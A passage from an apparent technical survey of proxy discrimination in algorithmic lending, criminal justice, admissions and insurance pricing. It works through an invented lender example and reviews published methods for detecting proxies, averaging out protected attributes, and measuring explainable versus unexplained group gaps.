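The last column gives mutual information, which measures how much, on average, knowing one fact reduces uncertainty about another. By this measure, being from the United States is more closely linked to the Asian or Pacific Islander group than being from Vietnam is, because so many more people are from the United States. The new test correctly identifies Vietnam as a proxy for that group, but it also flags Ecuador as a proxy for "other" race, even though almost three quarters of the people from Ecuador in the data are not in that category.

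Sharma also tested artificial features whose link with a group was known. In one, the group was concentrated in a narrow band in the middle of the feature's range. When the link was strongest, the largest share was 0.91, while the ordinary correlation was 0.02. The test was less reliable for borderline cases. Three features built to sit exactly at the threshold of 0.826 averaged between 0.74 and 0.81, so the test would often have missed them.

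The test's main weakness is the choice of *B*. The test flags district when *B* is 4 but clears it when *B* is 19, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either number. Sharma suggests setting *B* by measuring how strongly features that lenders already accept, such as credit scores, indicate group membership. That would keep lenders consistent, but it would also build any past mistakes into the standard.

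Most lenders don't know their applicants' race, so they would have to estimate it, often from surnames and addresses. Errors in the estimates make a proxy look weaker than it is. If the estimate were 0.9 for every member of group A and 0.1 for everyone else, group A's share in the North would appear to be 0.74 rather than 0.8, and the lender would need to lower the threshold to compensate. This correction assumes the errors do not depend on the feature being tested. It fails for district, because the estimate uses the applicant's address.

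The test also covers only simple proxies. With *B* = 5, the threshold for the invented lender is 0.83, and district and income each pass on their own. But 240 of the 280 steady earners in the North belong to group A, which is 86% and above the threshold.

### Adjusting a feature instead of deleting it

A lender usually deletes a feature that it considers a proxy, and loses any other information the feature contains about repayment. Sharma suggests changing the feature's values instead. A separate model calculates a correction from the applicant's other features, and the lender adds it to the proxy. This model is trained to reduce the group's largest share in any region while keeping the corrections small. The lender needs data on people's groups only during training.

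On artificial data, every feature that had failed the test passed after adjustment. The most predictive ones kept between 68% and 90% of the accuracy that the lender would have lost by deleting them. On Californian census data, Sharma's test flagged education as a proxy for being recorded as "some other race". People in this group made up about 12% of the population and 29% of those who had not finished high school. This was only just enough for education to fail with *B* = 3, and it would have passed easily with *B* = 19, the value used elsewhere in the paper. One version of the adjustment cut the 29% share to 16% and kept about three quarters of education's contribution to accuracy. Adding random noise instead removed nearly all of that contribution before the share fell below 25%.

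This method has a serious problem. The correction depends only on features that the lending model also receives, so a flexible enough model could calculate the correction and recover the original values. The adjusted feature reveals less by itself, but all the features together reveal exactly as much about group membership as before. This probably helps explain why the adjustment reduces accuracy so little. The experiments also don't measure whether the adjustment narrows the gap in decisions between groups, which is what most applicants would care about.

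Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an online lending marketplace, paid for the research, and has applied for patents on some of the methods. The experiments use public or artificial datasets, so other researchers can check the results, but a lender has an interest in a method that lets it keep features it would otherwise have to delete.

### Choosing features by the information they add

A different approach is to ask what a feature says about the outcome that the protected attributes do not already say. Mukhopadhyay (2021), in *InfoGram and Admissible Machine Learning*, defines a feature's "safety index" as

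*F* = I(*Y*; *X* | *S*),

the mutual information between the outcome *Y* and the feature *X* among people with the same protected attributes *S*. A feature with an index near zero is inadmissible, because it has little predictive value except as a stand-in for those attributes. District has an index of exactly zero, since people from the same group repay equally often in the North and the South. Income has a positive index, so the lender could keep it.

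In the Adult data, Mukhopadhyay treated age, gender, race and marital status as protected. Capital gains, capital losses, occupation and education were both predictive and safe by this measure, while "relationship" was highly predictive but unsafe. A decision tree that used only the four safe features was about 83.5% accurate, and adding "relationship" left the accuracy about the same. The lender would therefore have no reason to keep "relationship", which reveals a lot about sex.

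The index can be too lenient, because a feature that almost perfectly reveals group still passes if it also adds some information about repayment. Sharma makes this objection to a similar definition attributed to the US Federal Reserve, and adds that the definition makes the same feature a proxy for one prediction and not for another. The index also does not detect features that should be excluded for other reasons. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, it selected a variable that Mukhopadhyay believes counts the days until a person's first offence or the end of the study, which a court could not know when deciding whether to release that person.

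Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues (2021), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection*, give each feature separate scores for accuracy and discrimination. The accuracy score measures how much information about the outcome would be lost without the feature. The discrimination score multiplies three quantities: the information about the outcome that the feature shares with the protected attribute, the strength of the link between the feature and the attribute, and the strength of that link among people with the same outcome. Because features overlap, they calculate both scores for sets of features, then use the Shapley value to score each feature by averaging what it adds to every possible set of the others.

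They applied this to 5,334 defendants in the COMPAS data, with race as the protected attribute. The number of previous offences had the highest accuracy score and the second-highest discrimination score. Age had the highest discrimination score and was among the three most useful predictors. The features a court would most like to keep were therefore the ones most strongly linked to race. They combine the two scores by subtracting a multiple of the discrimination score from the accuracy score, but someone has to choose the multiple.

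### A logical definition

Statistical measures treat being a proxy as a matter of degree, but Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, define it as a yes-or-no property. Their definition uses background knowledge, meaning rules about which combinations of features can occur. A feature is a proxy if there is some context in which its value determines the protected attribute. The context must not mention the feature or the attribute, it must not determine the attribute by itself, and at least one possible person must fit the context and have that feature value.

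Sonna and Grastien take an example from the German Credit data, in which they found no single women borrowing to buy a car. Any single person borrowing for a car in the data is therefore a man, so marital status is a proxy for gender among these borrowers. An applicant called Yahya is approved, and the explanation he receives mentions his marital status and reason for borrowing but not his gender. Since only men can fit that explanation, they count it as proxy discrimination.

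The definition covers complex proxies because the context can contain any number of features, but it excludes any proxy that does not predict the protected attribute with certainty. All eight combinations occur among the invented lender's applicants, so district is not a proxy by this definition, even though it correctly predicts the protected attribute for 80% of them. The definition is also sensitive to errors in the data. The German Credit data does not reliably record a borrower's sex, so the rule about single women may reflect how the data was coded rather than who took out the loans.

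### Proxies in free text

All of these methods assume that someone has already divided the facts about a person into separate features. A résumé has no column for sex or race, but it may say that the applicant captained a women's rugby team, which is evidence of both leadership and sex. Keeping the phrase reveals the applicant's sex, but deleting it also removes the evidence of leadership. A legitimate classifier must ignore the barred features, but nobody can say which part of the résumé those are.

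Deleting names from résumés removes only the most obvious clue. The hundreds of remaining words can contain many weak clues that add up to strong evidence, as they did for the lender with 15 features. Images pose the same problem. A chest X-ray has no separate feature for gender, yet a model Ceccon and colleagues trained on X-rays could tell men from women almost perfectly.

Testing whether a model uses such clues is harder than showing that they exist. Weerts and colleagues note that an auditor could easily discover that a program marks down résumés for containing the word "women's" by removing the word and rerunning the program. Writing style is much harder to test, because the auditor would need two résumés that differ only in how male or female they sound. For photographs, researchers can map which pixels affect a decision most, but if those pixels are on the face, the map does not show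 whether the model is responding to skin colour or to something else about the face.

Language models can respond to such clues even when nobody mentions a protected attribute. Sharma cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, which found that language models assigned worse outcomes to speakers of African American English in hypothetical cases on the basis of dialect alone. According to a 2026 study by Kondapally and colleagues, which Sharma also cites, this bias grows when a model compares texts in different dialects side by side, as it would when ranking job candidates for an employer. An audit that changes only the names on otherwise identical applications would not detect dialect bias.

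Sharma proposes screening text before a language model reads it. A classifier would estimate how strongly the text indicates membership of a group, and a second program would rewrite any text that indicated this too strongly, for example by removing references to the group or changing the dialect. Sharma has not tested this, and warns that researchers have done little to check whether rewriting someone's words in standard English preserves their meaning. If the rewrite changes the meaning, an applicant could be turned down because of something they didn't write.

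## What happens when a feature is removed

Suppose the hypothetical lender deletes the group column but keeps income and district. District has no effect of its own on repayment, but the classifier starts using it to predict repayment because it is the best remaining clue to an applicant's group. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, because leaving out a variable that affects the outcome distorts the apparent effect of every variable correlated with it.

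### How district acquires a weight

Of the 220 unsteady earners in the North, 160 belong to group A and repay at a rate of 0.6, while 60 belong to group B and repay at a rate of 0.4. Their combined rate is (160 × 0.6 + 60 × 0.4) / 220 = 0.545. The South has 40 unsteady earners from group A and 240 from group B, so the combined rate there is 0.429. A lender that does not know anyone's group sees a difference of 0.117 between the districts.

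The difference arises because group A makes up 0.727 of the unsteady earners in the North and 0.143 of those in the South, and an unsteady earner from group A is 0.2 more likely to repay than one from group B:

0.2 × (0.727 − 0.143) = 0.117.

The same arithmetic works for any linear model. Let β<sub>district</sub> and β<sub>group</sub> be the weights when the model includes both features, and let α be the difference in group A's share between the two districts, among people who are otherwise alike. A model without group gives district the weight

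β<sub>district</sub> + β<sub>group</sub> × α.

For the unsteady earners, β<sub>district</sub> is 0, β<sub>group</sub> is 0.2 and α is 0.584. The bias disappears only if group has no effect on repayment or district is unrelated to group.

Features that do affect the outcome also get the wrong weight. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) invent 100 defendants, half of them black and half white, and predict who will miss a court date. Of these defendants, 80% of the black ones and 30% of the white ones have a criminal record. A record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted risk if the model includes race, and 70.7 points if it doesn't. The extra 16.6 points are the weight on race (0.330) multiplied by the difference in the share of black defendants between people with a record and people without one. The larger weight raises the score of everyone with a record,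 and most of those people are black.

Even income, which everyone in the lending example accepts as legitimate, picks up a little of the effect of group. A steady income raises the chance of repayment by 30 points in group A and 40 points in group B, an average of 35. A lender that sees only income finds a difference of 38 points between applicants with a steady income and those without.

### Accuracy and approval rates

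When the lender uses income and district, it approves every steady earner and also the unsteady earners in the North, whose score of 0.545 is above one half. This table compares the result with the two classifiers from earlier.

| Features used | Correct decisions | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, district and group | 73.0% | 100% | 40% | 60 |
| Income and district | 71.0% | 92% | 52% | 40 |
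| Income alone | 69.0% | 60% | 40% | 20 |

Removing the group feature changes 100 decisions per 1,000 applicants. The lender now refuses the 40 unsteady earners from group A who live in the South and approves the 60 from group B who live in the North. Each change lowers the chance of a correct decision by 0.2, so the lender makes 20 more mistakes. Removing the district feature as well would bring the increase to 40.

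Each deletion narrows the gap by 20 points. Deleting group raises group B's approval rate from 40% to 52%, but then deleting district lowers both groups' rates and returns group B's to 40%. The 60 unsteady earners from group B who live in the North benefit from the proxy, because the lender mistakes them for members of group A. They would want the lender to keep district, although a regulator who looked only at the gap would want it dropped.

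### Averaging the attribute out

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a remedy that puts the protected attribute back into the model. The lender first fits its model to past loans with group included, so that the weights on income and district do not contain group's effect. Then, when it scores new applicants, it uses the population average for group in place of each applicant's own group.

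Half of the invented lender's applicants belong to group A, so an unsteady earner scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50, in the North and the South alike. A steady earner scores 0.85. The lender approves only scores above one half, so it approves the steady earners and refuses everyone else, exactly as if it had used income alone. (The unsteady earners are right on the line. If group A made up 51% of applicants, their score would be 0.502 and the lender would approve them all.)

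In this example the lender could have made the same decisions by deleting district, because district carries information only about group. The averaging method is more useful when a feature also carries other information. If jobs were scarcer in the South, so that people from both groups repaid less often there, averaging would keep that part of district's effect and remove the part that stands in for group. Pope and Sydnor tried the method on data from the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, an American programme that predicts which unemployed people are likely to need help finding work. They report that it eliminates proxy effects and preserves accuracy that would be lost if the contentious variables were banned.

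In Yang and Dobbie's example, the average predicted risk is 20% for white defendants and 80% for black defendants when the model uses race. Deleting race changes the averages to 32% and 67%, and averaging it out changes them to 37% and 64%. The 27-point gap that remains after averaging out race comes from the difference in criminal records. Yang and Dobbie regard that difference as warranted, but they accept that it may partly reflect biased policing. Their method corrects neither that bias nor bias in the recorded outcome, so if police rearrest black defendants more readily, the model still learns from those arrests. Using data from New York City's pretrial system, they found that averaging out race would lead to substantially fewer detentions of black defendants than commonly used algorithms would.

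Yang and Dobbie knew of no court that used the method, but they quote an interim report from Pennsylvania's sentencing commission that comes close to describing it. The commission left race and county out of its risk scale, although both predicted reoffending, and "statistically controlled for" them when it estimated the effects of the other factors.

### Insurance prices and masking

Actuaries have a version of the same idea. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, cite Pope and Sydnor as a forerunner and compare three prices. Write μ(*x*, *d*) for the expected claim of a policyholder with ordinary features *x* and protected attribute *d*. This is the best-estimate price. An insurer that ignores *d* charges the unawareness price,

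μ(*x*) = Σ μ(*x*, *d*) P(*d* | *x*),

and the discrimination-free price is

μ\*(*x*) = Σ μ(*x*, *d*) P\*(*d*),

where both sums run over the values of *d*, and P\* is usually each group's share of the population. The formulas differ only in their weights. P(*d* | *x*) is a guess at the policyholder's group from their other features, so an insurer that deletes the protected attribute is still making that guess, whether or not anyone intended it to.

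Suppose an insurer covers the lender against a loss of $1,000 on each loan. For an unsteady earner, the best-estimate price is $400 in group A and $600 in group B. The unawareness price is about $455 in the North and $571 in the South, and the discrimination-free price is $500 in both regions.

Insurers traditionally aim for premiums that equal expected losses, a standard that *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) calls actuarial fairness. The discrimination-free price does not always meet this standard. If the lender approved all 1,000 applicants, the insurer would expect to pay out $330,000 but collect only $325,000, because the averages don't reflect that group B has more unsteady earners. Lindholm and colleagues allow an insurer to choose different weights to close such a gap, which here would take a weight of about 0.467 on group A instead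 of 0.5.

The insurer also has to know people's protected attributes to fit the model, and many customers will not want to disclose their ethnicity. Lindholm and colleagues designed a neural network for this problem that takes only the ordinary features as inputs, produces one price for each possible group, and learns to predict group membership where it is not recorded. On synthetic data, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network when the records were complete. When many were incomplete, it did much better than a network that had to discard them.

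In *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2019) call their version "train then mask". They train on all the features, then set the protected attribute to the same value for everyone and adjust the cut-off to maximize the classifier's accuracy. If the invented lender treated everyone as a member of group A, steady earners would score 0.9 and unsteady earners 0.6. The old cut-off of one half would approve them all, but any cut-off from 0.6 to just under 0.9 would approve only the steady earners, which gives the same decisions as averaging.

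Ghili and colleagues also give a test for the problem that masking should solve. They say a classifier has latent discrimination if it ranks people within the same group differently from the most accurate classifier. For example, two unsteady earners from group A, one in each district, both repay with probability 0.6. The lender that deleted the group feature scores them 0.545 and 0.429, so it fails the test.

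The value chosen for the mask matters a great deal only when a feature counts in favour of people in one group and against people in another. Suppose that frequent changes of address are a good sign for rich borrowers and a bad sign for poor ones. A lender that treated everyone as rich would favour people who move often, and one that treated everyone as poor would penalise them. Averaging could cancel the two effects and make the feature useless. Ghili and colleagues' theorems exclude such cases.

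In their second method, Yang and Dobbie deliberately fit the model to white defendants only and apply it to everybody, reasoning that police records may describe white people's behaviour more accurately. In their example, this raises the weight on a criminal record from 54.1 to 66.6 points.

### Whether use in training is still use

All these methods need the protected attribute during training, and some people object to that. In the *Iowa Law Review*, Prince and Schwarcz list models that isolate the predictive power of "non-suspect variables" as a possible remedy for proxy discrimination. But they concede, in a passage that Yang and Dobbie quote, that the process "explicitly discriminates with respect to membership in a legally protected group".

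Yang and Dobbie reply that nobody's own race affects their score, so two people who differ only in race get the same result. They are right, so the finished model meets the definition of a legitimate classifier. Other people's race still affects everyone's score because it helps set the weights, so the model will not satisfy someone who wants race to play no part. Deleting the race column would not satisfy them either, because the weights then absorb race's effect.

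A more practical worry is that "used only in training" describes methods with opposite effects. Averaging out group gives district a weight of zero, while the disparate learning processes described earlier are designed to use district to bring the groups' approval rates together.

### Group-blind models that must equalise outcomes

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton and colleagues test disparate learning processes in several experiments. The first simulates 2,000 job applicants. Past employers hired on work experience alone, and men averaged about 11 years of it while women averaged about 5. Women also had longer hair, which employers ignored. An ordinary classifier was 96% accurate but hired women at only 26% of the rate for men. When they required equal hiring rates, the group-blind classifier reached them by favoring long hair, and its accuracy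 fell to 74%. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and hired long-haired men with much less.

The invented lender has the same difficulty. Only four of its 16 group-blind classifiers approve the two groups at equal rates. One approves everyone, one refuses everyone, one approves steady earners in the North and unsteady earners in the South, and one does the reverse. The third approves 280 people from each group but classifies only 50.6% of applicants correctly. It refuses 160 steady earners from group B, who repay at a rate of 0.8. A lender that could see group membership could approve the 280 people in each group who are most likely to repay, and would classify 65.8% of applicants correctly.

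Lipton and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any pair of approval rates, the most accurate rule approves the applicants in each group who are most likely to succeed, which in effect gives each group its own cut-off. A group-blind rule with the same approval rates can never be more accurate. The proof assumes that the decision-maker knows each applicant's true probability of success, and they acknowledge that poor data can make the gains hard to achieve in practice.

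They also used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme at a large American university. Men and women had been admitted at nearly equal rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. An ordinary model trained on these records admitted women at 71.4% of the rate for men. The group-blind method raised this to at most 77.6%. Separate cut-offs for men and women raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to about 100% with a loss of less than one point of accuracy. The group-blind method was meant to help women, but it also turned 43 applicants from admitted to rejected, and five of them were women whose records resembled those of typical male applicants.

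At the same accuracy, separate cut-offs did better than the group-blind method on four of five public datasets. The largest difference was in data on employees leaving a company, where the protected attribute was marital status. The ratio between the groups was 69% with the group-blind method and 100% with separate cut-offs. On the Adult income data, the figures were 29% and 53%. On the fifth dataset, both methods produced roughly equal rates.

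This is good evidence against banning group as an input while also requiring equal outcomes. It is less relevant to a lender that only deletes group and doesn't try to equalise anything.

### When a ban makes both groups worse off

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues made a broader case against blindness in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), using college admissions. They predicted American students' college grades with and without race. The predictor that included race let a college choose a class with better expected grades, whatever share of black students it wanted to admit, because the race-blind predictor ranked black applicants less accurately. On this view, a college that cares about equality should use the best available prediction and then set its cut-offs to get the class it wants.

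Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, ask when banning a feature is a mistake regardless of the regulator's priorities. In their model, a regulator decides what information a lender receives, and the lender then picks the most accurate rule. The regulator can withhold a feature, merge some of its values or add random noise to it. Regulators may disagree about how to trade accuracy against fairness, but all of them welcome a change that lowers both groups' error rates and narrows the gap between them.

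The answer depends on a property they call group balance. The remaining inputs are strictly group-balanced if the rule that suits each group best makes fewer mistakes about that group than about the other. Liang and colleagues prove that banning group identity makes every such regulator worse off if and only if the inputs are strictly group-balanced. (The "only if" part requires that the lender do no worse under either of those rules than it would with no information.)

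Banning a lender from using group membership can harm both groups. Suppose the lender's only other input is whether an applicant moves often, and half of each group does. In one group, frequent movers repay with probability 0.8 and everyone else with probability 0.2. In the other group, these probabilities are reversed. If the groups are the same size, a lender that doesn't know an applicant's group can't tell whether moving often makes that applicant more or less likely to repay, so it gives everybody a score of 0.5 and is right half the time. If it knew the group, it would be right for 80% of the applicants in each.

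The invented lender's inputs are not balanced in this sense. The best rule for group A is to approve everyone, which is wrong for 22% of group A and 44% of group B. The best rule for group B is to approve only steady earners, which is wrong for 30% of group A and 32% of group B. Group A has a lower error rate under both rules. The ban leaves group B's error rate unchanged, so a regulator who cared only about the worse-served group would lose nothing from it.

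The theorem compares the best results a regulator can achieve with and without group information. It does not imply that lenders should be given the group column, because the best result may involve blurring some feature for one group only. Liang and colleagues point out that a regulator can still be worse off if the lender sees everything.

When regulators can use group identity, such as race, banning any other feature that would change enough decisions also makes every regulator worse off. In one example, a test identifies qualified applicants perfectly in one group but is right only 60% of the time in the other, so it lowers the error rates from 50% in both groups to 0% and 40%. A regulator who cares most about equal error rates but cannot use group identity would rather ban the test as well. If allowed to use group identity, the same regulator could instead add noise to the first group's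 scores until both error rates were 40%, which is better for everyone than a ban.

Legal scholars have drawn practical conclusions from results like these. In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), Gillis argues that lending regulators cannot prevent discrimination by controlling a model's inputs and should examine its outputs instead. In *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (2026), Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues recommend starting with every potentially relevant variable, including sensitive ones, so that a model does not overlook patterns in small groups.

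### The case for input bans

The main practical advantage of a ban is that it is easier to check. An inspector who wants to know whether a lender uses group can look at the list of inputs. To check that a lender has averaged group out properly, the inspector needs the training data, the fitted model and the population shares, and has to judge whether the model was accurate for groups with few past loans. Small lenders and the regulator may not have anyone who can do this.

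Bans also limit deliberate misuse. The theorems mostly assume a decision-maker who wants to be accurate. A lender that wanted to exclude group B could do it perfectly with the group column. With district alone, its best option would be to refuse everyone in the South, which would fail to exclude a fifth of group B and would also exclude a fifth of group A. Liang and colleagues extend their result on group-balanced inputs to a lender that is mildly, but not strongly, hostile to one group. A ban offers less protection when the proxies are better, and it might barely hinder a lender with hundreds of features.

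Finally, a ban signals that the lender treats people alike whatever their group. Separate cut-offs may be more accurate, but the lender would have to tell some rejected applicants that someone from the other group with the same chance of repaying would have got the loan. Lipton and colleagues accept that people may see this as discrimination in its own right, and find the question especially difficult in the treatment of Asian applicants to American universities. This argument has less force against averaging, which treats any two applicants with the same income and district alike.

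Organisations are much more consistent about banning race than about banning its proxies. Yang and Dobbie reviewed eight well-known prediction tools in American criminal justice. All eight exclude race and use criminal history. Four exclude both education and employment, two exclude only education, and two exclude neither. Yang and Dobbie found no clear principle behind these choices.

Removing a feature sometimes barely changes a classifier's accuracy. The MacArthur study of violence among psychiatric patients, which collected 134 possible risk factors, found that accuracy "differed only trivially" when race was removed from its models. Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave a similar reason for leaving race out of a tool that screens reports of child abuse. Race may have added little because it had little to do with the outcome, or because the other features already revealed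 it and served as proxies. Accuracy would stay about the same in either case, but if the other features were proxies, omitted-variable bias would change their weights when race was removed. Comparing those weights with and without race can therefore distinguish the two explanations.

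## Group differences explained by legitimate features

An auditor can use the list of legitimate features to compare the decisions two groups receive. Statistical parity requires the groups to have equal approval rates overall, while conditional statistical parity requires equal rates only among people with the same legitimate features. The auditor can check either one from a record of the applicants and decisions, without access to the classifier.

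### Splitting a gap in two

*Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) argued that early methods for removing discrimination from classifiers overcorrected by aiming for equal overall rates across groups. In the Adult data, women work an average of 36.4 hours a week and men 42.4. A model that predicted the same average income for both would therefore assign men a lower income than women for the same hours.

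*Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders, 2013) splits the gap between groups into an "explainable" part and illegal discrimination. The shorter version that preceded this journal paper calls the second part "bad". One of their examples is an imaginary university with two programmes.

| | Medicine, women | Medicine, men | Computer science, women | Computer science, men |
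|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Acceptance rate | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% |

Žliobaitė and colleagues consider a university that accepts 19% of women and 41% of men, a gap of 22 points. Part of the gap exists because women are more likely to apply to medicine, which is harder to get into. They estimate each programme's acceptance rate without bias by averaging its rates for men and women, which gives 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. At those rates, the university would accept 24% of women and 36% of men. Programme choice therefore explains 12 points of the gap, and they attribute the other 10 to bias.

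In general, if *e* is the explanatory feature and *P*\*(+ | *e*) is the average of the two groups' acceptance rates at that value of *e*, the explainable part is

*D*<sub>expl</sub> = Σ [P(*e* | men) − P(*e* | women)] × *P*\*(+ | *e*).

Using each programme's actual acceptance rate, 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science, would be simpler and would make the explainable part 15.6 points. But medicine's rate is low partly because most of its applicants are women and the university is biased against women. A classifier that used the 17% would turn a bias against women into a bias against medicine. The simple average avoids this, but it assumes that men and women within a programme are equally capable and that the number of places can change, since medicine would have to accept 200 people instead of 170. Žliobaitė and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption is more realistic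 for loans than for university places.

The overall gap can even favour the group with the lower acceptance rate in every programme. If the women and men in the example swapped application patterns, the university would accept 31% of women and 29% of men, although women would still be 10 points behind in each programme. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. In a famous real case, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of male and 35% of female applicants to its graduate programmes in 1973, but within departments there was a small bias in favour of women.

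The bad part is a weighted average of the gaps within programmes, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel. If women were 10 points behind in medicine and 10 points ahead in computer science, and the two programmes had equal weight, the bad part would be zero even though sex affected decisions in both.

### The condition and the lender

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, give a stricter condition that rules out this kind of cancelling. They were writing about courts that decide whom to detain before trial. Their example is that courts should detain black and white defendants with the same number of prior convictions at equal rates. Let *d*(*X*) be the decision, *ℓ*(*X*) the legitimate features and *g*(*X*) the group. Conditional statistical parity means

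E[*d*(*X*) | *ℓ*(*X*), *g*(*X*)] = E[*d*(*X*) | *ℓ*(*X*)].

The next table applies the decomposition and the condition to the invented lender, with income as the only legitimate feature. All three classifiers approve every steady earner, so they differ only in how they treat unsteady earners.

| Features used | Unsteady earners approved, group A | Unsteady earners approved, group B | Overall gap (points) | Explained by income | Unexplained |
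|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, district and group | 100% | 0% | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Income and district | 80% | 20% | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Income alone | 0% | 0% | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Only the last classifier satisfies the condition. The second does not take an applicant's group as input, but it approves unsteady earners only in the North, so it approves 160 of the 200 in group A and 60 of the 300 in group B.

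### How the condition relates to input restrictions

A classifier that uses only legitimate features satisfies conditional statistical parity in any population. Its decision has the form *h*(*ℓ*(*x*)), where *ℓ*(*x*) is the legitimate part of the input *x*. Everyone with the same legitimate features *ℓ* therefore gets the same decision *h*(*ℓ*), so the approval rate at *ℓ* is *h*(*ℓ*) in both groups.

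The converse is false. Suppose the lender approves all steady earners, and approves unsteady earners only if they are in group A and live in the North, or are in group B and live in the South. If it then approves 160 of the 200 unsteady earners in group A and 240 of the 300 in group B, the rate is 80% in both groups and the condition holds. Yet the lender approves an unsteady earner in the North who is in group A and refuses one who is in group B, so changing only the applicant's group changes the decision.

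Sixteen of the lender's 256 possible classifiers satisfy the condition. Four use income alone, and the other 12 combine group and district in ways that happen to balance. If the lender leaves group out, only the four income-only classifiers satisfy the condition, so it rules out any reliance on district. This works because the two groups live in different places. If half of each group lived in the North at each income level, every group-blind classifier would satisfy the condition, including those that use district.

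Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe the condition as closely related to "fairness through blindness". But they also prove that the best classifier satisfying it generally has a separate cut-off for each combination of group and legitimate features. (The proof assumes that people's risks vary continuously.)

Suppose the lender also learns each applicant's savings, which are not on its list of legitimate features. Among unsteady earners, the chances of repayment are then spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.8 in group A and from 0.2 to 0.6 in group B. The most accurate rule that approves equal shares of both groups approves 45% of each, with a cut-off of 0.62 for group A and 0.42 for group B. Under this rule, the lender refuses an applicant from group A with a 0.60 chance of repaying but lends to one from group B with a 0.45 chance. A lender that adopted conditional statistical parity to ignore group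 membership would therefore have a reason to use it.

### Removing only the unexplained part

Žliobaitė and colleagues propose two ways to change the training data so that a classifier learns only the explainable part of a gap. The first, "local massaging", splits past applicants by the explanatory feature and ranks those in each part by how likely they were to be accepted. It then changes the labels of the most borderline cases until both groups reach the average acceptance rate. For medicine in the university example, this means relabelling 40 rejected women as accepted and 10 accepted men as rejected. The second method duplicates some borderline cases and deletes others, without changing any labels.

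The researchers tested both local methods on 15,696 people from the Adult data, treating each of the other features in turn as the explanation for the income gap between men and women. Deleting gender from the training data left some of the bad discrimination in place. Older methods that equalised overall rates overcorrected when the explanation was marital status, and disadvantaged men. The local methods removed almost all the bad discrimination, except when massaging used "relationship" as the explanation. Accuracy fell by at most 5%, and some fall was expected because the researchers measured accuracy against the original, biased records. The methods worked less well on 60,420 records from the Dutch census, where few features were strongly related to gender.

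The "relationship" feature accounted for a large share of the income gap, but mostly because it encodes people's sex. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave lawyers to decide whether such an explanation is acceptable.

### Features that are neither barred nor exempt

*Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) divides features into protected attributes, "critical" features and "general" features. A decision-maker may weigh critical features heavily even if they widen the gap between groups. One example is a coding test for engineers who write safety-critical software. This exemption is based partly on the business-necessity defence in American employment law. All other features, such as reference letters, are general, and a decision-maker may use them to improve accuracy as long as they add no disparity of their own.

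If income is a critical feature and district is a general one, the hypothetical lender may use district, but not the information district carries about group. Averaging out group is meant to achieve the same thing.

To measure the disparity that critical features do not account for, Dutta and colleagues start from a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature arises from the protected attribute and from unobserved background factors such as ability. Total disparity is zero exactly when changing the protected attribute, with the background factors held fixed, never changes the output. They want the non-exempt part to have six properties:

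- It is zero if the protected attribute has no influence on the output.
- It is positive if the output reveals something about the protected attribute that the critical features do not.
- It is positive for certain hidden effects that cancel out in the averages, and zero if the influence comes entirely from the critical features.
- It equals the total disparity if no feature is critical.
- It never rises when a general feature becomes critical.
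- It is zero if every feature is critical.

Their measure has all six:

*M*<sub>NE</sub> = min Uni((*Z*, *U*<sub>a</sub>) : (*Ŷ*, *U*<sub>b</sub>) | *X*<sub>c</sub>).

Here *Z* is the protected attribute, *Ŷ* is the output, *X*<sub>c</sub> is the set of critical features, and *U*<sub>a</sub> and *U*<sub>b</sub> are the two groups into which the background factors are divided. "Uni" stands for unique information, which is the information about the protected attribute and *U*<sub>a</sub> that the output and *U*<sub>b</sub> provide but the critical features do not. The minimum is over all ways of dividing the background factors. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that other measures could have the same six properties, so whether the result is zero matters more than its exact size.

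### Masked disparity

Dutta and colleagues call the hidden effects in the third property "masked disparity". In their example, a company shows an advertisement for a software job to men with high coding scores and women with low ones. If half of each sex scores highly, equal shares of men and women see the advertisement, but no high-scoring woman does.

Conditional statistical parity detects the problem if the coding score is a critical feature, but not if it is only a general feature, because the condition compares people with the same score only in the first case. That comparison shows that all high-scoring men see the advertisement and no high-scoring women do. The lender that approves unsteady earners from group A in the North and group B in the South similarly uses district to hide discrimination.

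A stricter condition, justifiable fairness, requires parity among people with the same critical features, and also among people who share those features and any selection of the general ones. The lender fails this condition when district is added to the comparison, because among unsteady earners in the North it approves everyone in group A and no one in group B. In this invented example, only the four classifiers that use income alone pass.

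Not all masking is harmful. *An Information-Theoretic Quantification of Discrimination with Exempt Features* (2020), an earlier paper by the same researchers, gives the example of a company that combines each person's race with a coin toss. The company would be deciding at random, which could even prevent discrimination. The earlier measure therefore exempted masks that did not come from critical features. The later measure counts them, because the mask could instead be a coding score.

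### What observed data cannot show

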